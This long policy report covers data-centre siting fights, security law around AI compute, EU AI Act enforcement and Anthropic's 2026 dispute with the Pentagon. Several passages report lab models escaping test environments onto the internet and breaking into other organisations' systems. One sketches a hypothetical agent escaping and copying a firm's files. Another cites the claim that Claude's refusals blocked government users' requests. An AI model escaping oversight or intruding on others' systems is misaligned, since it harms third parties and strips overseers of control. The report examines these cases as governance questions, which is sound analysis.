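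MIDA's earlier projects suggest that its military test is not very demanding. One, a 381-room hotel at the Deer Valley ski resort, offers 100 rooms at special rates to serving and retired members of the armed forces. Morris said that MIDA does turn down proposals with no military component. A large data centre could probably meet the same standard by reserving a small part of its capacity for the Air Force.

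Stratos also shows how a security argument can be used against a project's opponents. O'Leary claimed that critics of Stratos had links to China, and several of them are suing him and the Fox News Network for defamation in federal court.

#### Can voters overturn the decision?

Residents formed a group called Box Elder Accountability Referendum and applied to put the commissioners' two resolutions to a public vote. In May the county attorney, Stephen Hadfield, rejected the applications because the resolutions were "administrative actions" rather than new laws, according to KSL's *Box Elder County officials rebuff effort to force ballot questions*. Utah voters can hold referendums only on legislation. The group sued on 3 June, and O'Leary Digital joined the case on the county's side.

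The company argues that the commissioners merely carried out the existing MIDA statute. The county says that it agreed to the landowners' request and settled the terms of a contract, according to KSL NewsRadio's *O’Leary Digital, Box Elder County press court to dismiss data center foes’* (2026). But the residents have a fair point, because the vote gave a different body taxing and planning powers over a large part of the county, which looks more like making law than applying it.

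A second issue is whether the county could withdraw its consent if voters wanted it to. State law makes that consent "irrevocable", and the case may depend on this word (Banta, 2026, *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters*). If the judge reads it strictly, the commissioners' vote on 4 May was the county's only chance to refuse.

Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive nonprofit, and five unnamed residents have sued to challenge the statute itself. They argue that the legislature may regulate referendums but cannot abolish the right to hold them by declaring a decision irrevocable. They also argue that two state legislators violated a constitutional ban on holding two offices by sitting on MIDA's board (Cabrera 2026, *Nonprofit’s lawsuit challenges not only Stratos Project, but MIDA’s code*). A win on either ground could also affect MIDA's other projects.

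All three lawsuits were still pending on 1 October, and the November election passed without a vote on Stratos. Perry thinks a win would disappoint the residents, because repealing the resolutions would leave the developer free to build on unzoned land without the MIDA agreement. This argument is less plausible now than it was in May, because the county has since changed its zoning rules.

#### The political cost

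Stuart Adams, the president of the Utah Senate and chair of MIDA's board, lost the June Republican primary to Stephanie Hollist. Anger over Stratos was a key factor, according to States Newsroom's *After data center debacle, Gov. Cox says MIDA has had ‘mission creep’* (2026). Perry and another commissioner, Boyd Bingham, lost their primaries the same month. Several factors affect primaries, but three defeats of officials so closely tied to one project are hard to attribute to chance.

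Cox retreated too. In May Cox had said that MIDA was a "quasi state entity" outside the governor's control, though the governor appoints most of its voting members. By August Cox was calling for "major reform", saying that MIDA had drifted from its original purpose and that elected officials should have more say over its projects. In 2025 Cox had backed a bill to create an agency to coordinate MIDA and similar bodies, but legislators from both parties thought the bill concentrated too much power.

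Nobody in this chain accepted responsibility for the decision. The governor pointed to MIDA, as did Perry when asked whether the project would go ahead, and MIDA's spokesperson said it was "not a policy maker". An authority like MIDA speeds up approval partly because voters struggle to work out whom to blame, and in June they blamed everyone they could hold to account.

#### Where the project stands

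O'Leary agreed in June to halve the area to 20,000 acres after an appeal from Adams. The campus would take up about half of that, and the rest would be open land, possibly with solar panels or batteries, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Designing the Box Elder County data center is ‘full steam ahead’*. MIDA said in July that it had paused its own work because it had nothing to decide. The company's chief executive, Paul Palandjian, said the project itself was not on hold, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. The first phase would have 1.5 GW of generating capacity.

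Water is now the main obstacle. The developer withdrew its first application on 6 May after nearly 4,000 people and groups filed protests, which do not carry over to a new application. Critics say a change to Utah law earlier in the year makes it harder for the state engineer, who decides on water rights, to consider the wider public interest.

O'Leary Digital filed a new water application on 15 October. It describes 11 clusters of data-centre buildings and a 7.5 GW power station, according to KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*. Ben Abbott, an ecologist who runs a nonprofit devoted to the Great Salt Lake, doubts the figures are possible because, he says, the station would have to produce 10 to 100 times more power per unit of water than the best plants today. The application also describes the station as combined-cycle gas plants in one place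 and as reciprocating engines in another, and the two use water differently.

At full size, the campus and power station would consume about 987 acre-feet (320 million gallons) of water a year. In the spring, the state had compared the campus's continuing water demand to a large office complex's. Palandjian compares it to a golf course's in southern Utah, and the company says the land's current irrigation uses more. Five environmental groups filed a formal protest on 1 December, arguing that the water would otherwise reach the shrinking lake, according to KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application*.

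The next day, the commissioners unanimously banned new data centres in unincorporated areas unless they need less than 10 MW of power and less than 10 acre-feet of water a year. They also zoned the previously unzoned land. Stratos, the largest data centre ever proposed in the county, is exempt and can still go ahead, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*. Perry, who leaves office in January, wished the county had passed such a law years ago.

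### Boulder City, Tucker County and Nashville

Three other disputes put the decision in different hands.

The dispute near Boulder City, Nevada, is over a data centre on federal land, where local zoning generally does not apply. Opponents therefore need another way to stop it, and one option is a bill to ban data centres on federal land. Congress clearly has the power to pass such a ban, but a bill needs both chambers and the president, whereas a county board can refuse a project in one evening. The use of federal land for data centres matters much more in Nevada than in Ohio or Georgia, because the federal government owns about 80% of Nevada.

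In Tucker County, West Virginia, Fundamental Data plans to build a gas-fired power station for a data centre between the small towns of Thomas and Davis. West Virginia bars local limits on data centres that the state certifies, so the state air permit was the main decision residents could contest. The company blacked out much of the public copy of its application, claiming the details were trade secrets. State regulators accepted the claim and issued the permit in August 2025. Residents and environmental groups appealed to the state's Air Quality Board, but they had to argue about emissions without knowing some basic facts about the plant.

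Nashville's mayor, by contrast, tried to use eminent domain against a data centre. Eminent domain could stop a project even where the zoning already allows it, but it is expensive. The city has to pay the market value of the land, which may have risen because a data-centre developer wants it. Few rural counties could afford this. The city also needs a public use for the site, such as a park, and cannot take it simply to keep a company out.

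| Dispute | Who holds the main decision | What opponents can still use | Role of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratos, Utah | MIDA, after county consent | Lawsuits; state air and water permits | Brought the project under MIDA |
| Boulder City, Nevada | Federal government, as landowner | State permits; a bill in Congress | Not needed; ownership is enough |
| Tucker County, West Virginia | State | State air permit | One of the reasons behind the state law |
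| Nashville, Tennessee | City | Eminent domain, if the city can pay | None |

Of the four places, Tucker County had the least influence and Nashville the most. Box Elder County falls between them because it had a vote, but it voted under pressure and may be unable to reverse the decision. This ranking depends more on state law and money than on how strongly residents felt.

### What companies offer in return

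The state said Stratos would bring Box Elder County $30 million a year in its early phases and up to $108 million when complete. The developer also promised $16.2 million in advance for services such as police and fire, 2,000 permanent jobs, and land that ranchers could lease back for grazing. These would be large sums for a rural county, but most of them depend on the company building a campus several times the size of any now running, so the advance payment is the firmest part of the offer.

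West Virginia's law gives host counties much less. A county keeps 30% of the property tax from a certified data centre, and half goes into a fund for cutting the state's income tax. The county can therefore lose most of the revenue that might have persuaded it to accept a data centre, as well as the right to refuse one.

The main offer at national level is about electricity prices. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the power their data centres need, and to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades that serve them, so that households would not pay through higher bills. The pledge is voluntary, and senators blocked a ratepayer protection bill in September 2026, so state utility regulators are best placed to hold the companies to it.

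Stratos already offered residents roughly what the pledge offers. The campus would generate all its own electricity and, according to the state, would not raise anyone's bills. Residents still opposed it because of water, air pollution and the way officials had handled the decision. Supplying the electricity from a gas plant on the site may make some of these objections worse.

### Security claims and ordinary objections

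The security claim gave MIDA a reason to take on Stratos. Without a military component, O'Leary Digital would have had to deal with the county directly or find another state agency. The claim did not shorten the air or water reviews, and the water application has gone through the usual advertising and protest period. West Virginia's legislature similarly used security as an argument for moving decisions to the state. After that change, nobody had to prove that a particular data centre mattered to national defence.

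Residents' objections to Stratos mostly concerned the Great Salt Lake, air quality, the size of the site and the speed of the vote, rather than defence. Military use would not resolve any of these objections, since a campus used by the Air Force would need as much water as one used by a chatbot company. Supporters could reply that the country should accept some local damage for the sake of defence, but they would then have to explain how much of the campus the military needs and why it has to be in the Hansel Valley. Morris's reasons for choosing the valley included a gas pipeline, fibre-optic cables and educated workers nearby, which would suit any commercial data centre.

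The secrecy was also ordinary commercial secrecy, and neither developer relied on classified information. Box Elder County residents heard about the project late because the developer was still negotiating with landowners and the state. Tucker County residents could not read the permit application because the company claimed commercial confidentiality. Officials could fix much of this with simple rules, such as requiring a minimum notice period before a vote and public figures for water and power use. Box Elder County has now adopted one such rule, which requires any future large project to go before the planning commission first.

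## Who oversees compute once it is a security matter

Security law can keep facts from the public for longer than the commercial secrecy in Box Elder and Tucker counties can. Under it, agencies that deal with threats learn more about a site, while residents, journalists and some civil regulators may learn less.

### What the security agencies gain

Designation alone would give American agencies few new powers over a data centre, because vetting and inspection usually need a separate statute or a contract. Grid companies, for example, must check the backgrounds of staff with access to their most important systems. The Department of Homeland Security inspected high-risk chemical plants and had workers checked against the terrorist watch list until Congress let that programme expire in July 2023. No comparable programme covers data centres.

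The Pentagon could learn more about a campus from one defence contract than CISA would from designating the whole sector. A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, its staff need personal clearances, and a Pentagon agency inspects the premises and examines any foreign ownership. In return, cleared employees can attend classified briefings about who is trying to break in and how, which is valuable to a lab whose model weights a foreign intelligence service might steal.

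President Trump has told the security agencies to take a larger role. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that a June 2026 memo directs them to guard frontier models and the data centres behind them from foreign adversaries. The memo replaced a Biden memo on the same subject, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

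CISA is poorly placed to benefit. Axios reported in May that cuts had removed about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, although the agency planned to hire more than 300 people. A draft executive order would have had the Treasury set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with help from CISA, the White House and the NSA, although CISA had previously been the central agency for that work. In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees a wider shift of AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies.

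Intelligence agencies have a conflict of interest in overseeing compute. Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* points out that governments are the only legitimate actors with a reason to find software flaws and keep them hidden, because their spies can exploit those flaws. An agency that learned of a flaw in a data centre's control software might want to warn the operator, or to stay silent if a rival country used the same software.

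### How infrastructure information becomes secret

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 lets a company send security information to the Department of Homeland Security and ask for it to be protected from disclosure. If the department accepts it as "protected critical infrastructure information", the public cannot get it through a federal freedom-of-information request. State and local governments that receive a copy cannot release it under their own public-records laws. If the company submitted the information in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. An official who knowingly leaks it can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

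The protection has limits that matter in a planning dispute. It covers only information that is not normally public and that the company volunteers, so it excludes anything the company submits to get a licence or permit. A developer could protect a study of how saboteurs might disable its chillers, but not the water figures in its permit application. A county that measures the site's water use itself can publish the result.

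A further limit is that the federal restriction binds those who receive protected information from the department, not those who submit it. A California court applied this limit in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009). The county had refused to release its digital map of land parcels, partly because it had submitted the map to the department for protection. The court ruled that the county had to release the map under state law.

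Data-centre operators can probably use the 2002 act already, because it uses the 2001 law's broad definition of critical infrastructure. Making AI a formal critical infrastructure sector would remove any doubt and might lead more companies to seek the act's protection. CIRCIA, the law on mandatory incident reports, has a similar exemption from disclosure, which will apply once reporting begins. Freedom-of-information law separately exempts classified documents, trade secrets and some law-enforcement records.

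### How judges treat security claims

Courts can review most government secrecy, but they defer considerably to officials. In 2003 a federal court in Utah let the government withhold maps of the areas that would flood if the Hoover or Glen Canyon dams failed. An environmental group wanted the maps, and people living downstream presumably would too, but the court accepted that terrorists could use them. A map of the likely damage from an explosion at a data centre's gas plant would raise the same issue.

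Courts defer to the government even more on staff vetting. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a worker at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board reviewing his dismissal could not examine the reasons for the denial. An engineer who lost a clearance after raising a safety concern would struggle to prove that the concern was the real reason.

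Secrecy can also make an environmental duty impossible to enforce. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), campaigners wanted the Navy to publish an environmental study of storing nuclear weapons at a base. Because the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any, the Supreme Court ruled that no court could decide whether it had to write a study.

Judges do not accept every claim, though. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident near Puget Sound asked for maps showing how far an explosion at a naval munitions depot would reach. The Navy argued that disclosure would threaten security, but the Supreme Court held that the exemption the Navy relied on covered only personnel matters. The justices added that the Navy could classify such material or ask Congress for a new exemption. Courts usually ask first whether a statute permits the secrecy, so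 the wording of any AI-sector law would matter a great deal.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. Its name follows an executive order that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

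Trump did not say what powers the force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). A presidential announcement gives it no authority of its own over private companies, so it has to rely on its members' legal powers. Ferguson's commission can demand documents from companies and sue them for deceiving customers. Clayton has less power over them. ODNI, the director's office, describes the job as leading the intelligence agencies and advising the president. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May, would deny the director any police, subpoena or law-enforcement powers. A similar ban has applied to the CIA since 1947.

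The force will first produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, due within 120 days, or around 1 February 2027. Riley reports that it will also examine how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches, and that recommendations on using agencies' existing powers will follow. Even without a new law, the force might therefore change who hears about the next escaped agent.

Under its charter, the force must plan for threats that AI makes possible while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Trump also wants it to keep America ahead. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high" and has rejected a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown to allow more testing. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of duties, as it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up. The comparison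 is loose because the force is only a coordinating body, but a finding that a model needed more tests would put the force's leader in an awkward position.

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure companies. This would give these outsiders a chance to speak, but no right to see what the force reads.

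### Testing institutes and Congress

In 2023 the American and British governments each set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the British one is now the AI Security Institute. Neither started with a legal power to demand a model or stop its release, so they test what the labs agree to let them test.

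Both have worked on security questions from early on. ExecutiveGov describes a taskforce in which the American institute joined other departments and agencies to test AI for national-security risks. Testers need some classified knowledge, since someone who doesn't know how a weapon works can hardly judge whether a model explains it correctly. Because that knowledge is classified, some results will never be made public.

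An American lab may find it hard to refuse tests even when they are optional. Trump's executive order of June 2026 creates a voluntary framework for certain frontier models, and Tews (2026), in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, asks whether it could become coercive in practice. Officials could make it so, without any change in the law, by quietly making participation a condition of government contracts.

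Congressional committees have stronger powers than either institute. They can subpoena companies and officials, hold public hearings and cut an agency's budget. The 2002 act does not stop the department from giving these committees protected infrastructure information. But once compute is labeled a security matter, different committees do most of the oversight. The commerce committees oversee the Commerce Department's testers, mostly in public. Intelligence agencies answer mainly to the two intelligence committees, which have fewer than 50 of the 535 members of Congress and often meet in private. Those members may learn things that would never come out in a public hearing, but they cannot share them with voters.

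### The European Commission's civil inquiry

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached the internet during tests and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's model attacked three organisations. The European Commission's civilian AI Office is handling the incidents under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation.

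The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is still at an early legal stage. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies first handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. The office then sent formal requests covering security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could open in December or January, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

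#### What the Commission can demand

If the replies are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text of this power, also lets the office evaluate models to investigate risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

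The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets evaluators ask for source code, model weights and "the infrastructure used for hosting" a model, and for as much access as the company's own employees have. In an urgent case, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the European market even before opening proceedings.

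These powers could conflict with American security rules. The Commission may require a company to turn off logging of the Commission's evaluators, so that the company cannot monitor the evaluation. An American rule for a protected site might well require a log of everyone who accesses the weights. A lab subject to both a European order and an American security contract might be unable to comply with both.

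The Commission also needs people to use its powers. Before enforcement began in August, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission can appoint outside experts, but they must be independent of the company, and recent contracts with a lab count against them. This limits the choice, because many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for a lab.

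#### Whether the law covers a test that went wrong

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because they happened during tests. The act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act uses that phrase for deliberate trials, so it poorly describes an accidental escape. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the inquiry think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

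Both readings have a drawback. If the exemption covers everything before release, the most dangerous tests fall outside the law meant to control dangerous models. If it does not, a university laboratory might be unsure whether its own experiments must comply with the law. A court could avoid much of this problem by relying on the duties that apply only to the most advanced models, which few universities can afford to build.

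### What the AI Act's security exclusion covers

Under a separate exclusion in Article 2(3), the act does not apply to AI systems put on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. One reason for it, given in *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), is that the EU treaty leaves national security to member states.

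The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A system that a lab builds and only an intelligence service uses is outside the act, but the act applies if the lab also sells the system to hospitals. A company therefore cannot remove a popular chatbot from the Commission's oversight by signing a defence contract.

Designating a data centre as critical infrastructure would not trigger the exclusion either, because a data centre is not an AI system and most frontier sites serve many customers. The exclusion also refers only to AI systems, whereas the research exemption in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) names both systems and models. The Commission could therefore argue that a general-purpose model stays within its powers even when one system built on it has gone to the military.

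The boundary is still unclear. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing. In 2020 the EU's top court held that a government that made phone companies hand over customers' data could not escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security. A court might treat a system for watching protests as policing even if the government describes it as national security.

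### Information about protesters

Relying on unnamed sources, Boguslaw alleged in November 2026 that designation would mainly help companies and federal police share information about the industry's critics.

The industry's public case for sharing information is about technical dangers. In its testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, stressed the value of channels through which companies can tell policymakers and the public about vulnerabilities and risks, and declined to lobby for particular measures. Like the proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the testimony gives good grounds for sharing details of an attack on a server, but it doesn't explain what would happen to a file on a resident who organises a march.

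Some monitoring of AI's critics already takes place without any designation. Philadelphia police have scanned social media for posts opposing AI data centres, according to a police document described in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026). *Private Intelligence Firms Are Selling Dossiers on AI and Data Center Critics* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that private firms do similar work. A later article, *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026), cites new hires and comments in interviews to accuse Anthropic of building its own system. The police document is the strongest evidence of the three because it comes from the people doing the monitoring.

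*Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that in September the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals through public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The warning named no protests, but it came two days after Trump began blaming opposition to AI on China. The main foreign-agent laws apply to people who act for a foreign power, at its request or under its direction. They don't cover a farmer who opposes a campus because he is worried about his well, even if China would be pleased to see the campus fail.

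Companies can already tell the police about a public post or a threat to their staff, so designation would not give them a general permission they lack. It would also leave the limits on government files in place. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people use their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorised law-enforcement work. Federal rules also bar police intelligence databases that receive certain federal grants from storing a person's political views unless those views relate directly to a suspected crime.

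Designation could change how much contact companies have with security officials and how much of it outsiders can check. Law-enforcement and intelligence officials can already meet companies in private under ANCHOR-CI. If a company filed a report on "threats" to its site as protected infrastructure information, the people named in it would struggle to find out that it existed. Boguslaw's claim that surveillance is the main purpose of designation goes further than this evidence, but the worry about misuse is well founded. Congress or the department could address much of that worry by barring reports about lawful protest from these channels and having an inspector check compliance.

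### "Cybersecurity" as a reason

Congress has several bills that would give someone the power to restrain a frontier model, and they disagree about who. Mailyn Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, describe three of them:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models.
- Senator John Kennedy's bill, which the Senate blocked in September, would leave the switch with private companies.
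- The FRONTIER Act would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors. Its sponsors don't want AI governance "buried inside the national security apparatus".

Fidler and Kristoffersen warn that in this debate "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. Everyone involved in the bills wants secure models, so appealing to security doesn't help a legislator decide whether a cabinet secretary, a company or an auditor should control the switch. That choice depends on whom people trust, how fast a decision has to be, and who bears the consequences if it is wrong. Similarly, calling a data centre a cybersecurity matter doesn't help a county decide whether to allow it on a particular site.

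The best defense of the "security" label is that it is sometimes accurate. When a model breaks into another company's computers, investigators first need to find out how it got out, what it accessed, and whether it is still there. Experienced intrusion investigators will answer those questions sooner than a new AI regulator would, and they may need classified information about similar attacks. Security law also already exists, while Congress has failed for years to agree on a general AI law.

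This is a good argument for letting security agencies handle break-ins and stolen weights, but a much weaker one for letting them decide which models companies may release or where companies may build. The government could have a security agency set standards for access controls and logging, and leave those larger decisions to a civil regulator whose reasons the public could read.

### One incident report and its readers

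Suppose an agent under test at a campus like Abilene gets onto the internet and copies files from a small software firm in Lyon. The lab writes a ten-page report on the incident, including how the agent escaped and how much compute it used.

Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Unless the research exemption applies, AI Office officials read the full report and may pass it to an appointed expert, who must keep it confidential. If the Commission later issues preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to respond and can see the documents mentioned in them. Normally, only named outside lawyers and experts can see the rest of the file unredacted.

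In the United States, the lab might send the same report to the Department of Homeland Security and ask for protection. If the incident happened during classified work, the report would probably be classified too.

| Reader | Civil: AI Act | Security: protected information | Security: classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | AI Office; national authorities where relevant | Authorised federal, state and local officials | Cleared officials who need it |
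| Outside experts | Those the Commission appoints | Contractors who accept the rules | Cleared contractors |
| Legislators | No automatic access | Congress and its auditors | Mainly the relevant committees, in private |
| The firm in Lyon | No automatic access | A warning, without the source | Usually nothing |
| The county that hosts the site | Same as the public | Officials with a protective role, who may not publish it | Usually nothing |
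| Journalists and residents | Perhaps a redacted copy, often after the case ends | Not through a records request | Not until declassification |

The civil route is less transparent than its supporters sometimes imply, and American legislators have clearer access to a protected report than members of the European Parliament have to the Commission's file. But the civil route has a defined end. If the Commission fines the lab, it must give reasons, which the lab can challenge before the EU's Court of Justice, whereas the Department of Homeland Security can file a protected report without ever issuing a decision about it.

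The lab can still publish its own account in the first two cases, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer. Under a classified contract, it would need the government's permission.

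## Dealings between AI labs and governments since 2025

A lab that takes classified work gives the government some control over what the lab may publish. Governments can also pressure labs as their customers, lenders, landlords and licensors. The best-documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, because the company sued and the government had to file its internal memos in court.

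### The limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed military users some uses that it denied ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or stop it from breaking them.

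In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to put it to "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that legislators had written surveillance law before AI changed what a government could do with people's data. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

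The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier deciding how the military could use its product. Congress and the courts already set limits on the armed forces, and officials thought a supplier with its own limits would have a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who negotiated for the government, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Having to make such a call would worry any commander, but the company was offering it as a way to relax its rules. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

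### The ultimatum of February 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, so no court has ruled on it. A priority order can require a company to serve the Pentagon before other customers, but it is much less clear that it can change a product's terms of use. Commerce Department rules allow a company to reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions were such terms, and the Pentagon could have replied that the company negotiated its military terms case by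 case.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

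Hegseth's order, read literally, threatened Anthropic's access to compute as well as its sales. Anthropic rents much of its computing from companies such as Amazon and Google, which also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If those companies had obeyed the order, Anthropic could have lost access to the machines that train and run Claude, even if the government had taken no action against any data centre.

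The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Two courts heard the dispute because the Pentagon used two procurement laws. Anthropic challenged the use of section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, in a federal court in California. The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company the government excludes under this act can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

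#### California

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin held that this meant covert acts, not open argument about a contract.

She also found little evidence of a technical risk. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before using it, and the government offered no evidence that their tests would miss such tampering.

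The procedure was also faulty. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating with the company. His memo was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

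Anthropic relied on *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel case, to argue that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using Claude, but Lin found that it had not proved this. She struck down the agencies' actions because of their motive and procedure, so if a president quietly told agencies to change suppliers for ordinary reasons, the order might be much harder to challenge. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

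#### Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, declining on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. They also held that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance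 to contest the decision. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer had argued that Hegseth was legally required to look for less intrusive measures, and that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

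The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but the judges drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Lin wanted a concrete reason to suspect sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority found it enough that Anthropic designs Claude to refuse some tasks and disagreed with the Pentagon about which ones. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so this reasoning could apply to other labs. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

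| Power the government claimed | What happened in court |
|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Anthropic never disputed it |
| DPA order to supply Claude without limits | Threatened only; no ruling |
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out; the claim that he lacked authority failed |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | The government conceded that no statute allowed it |
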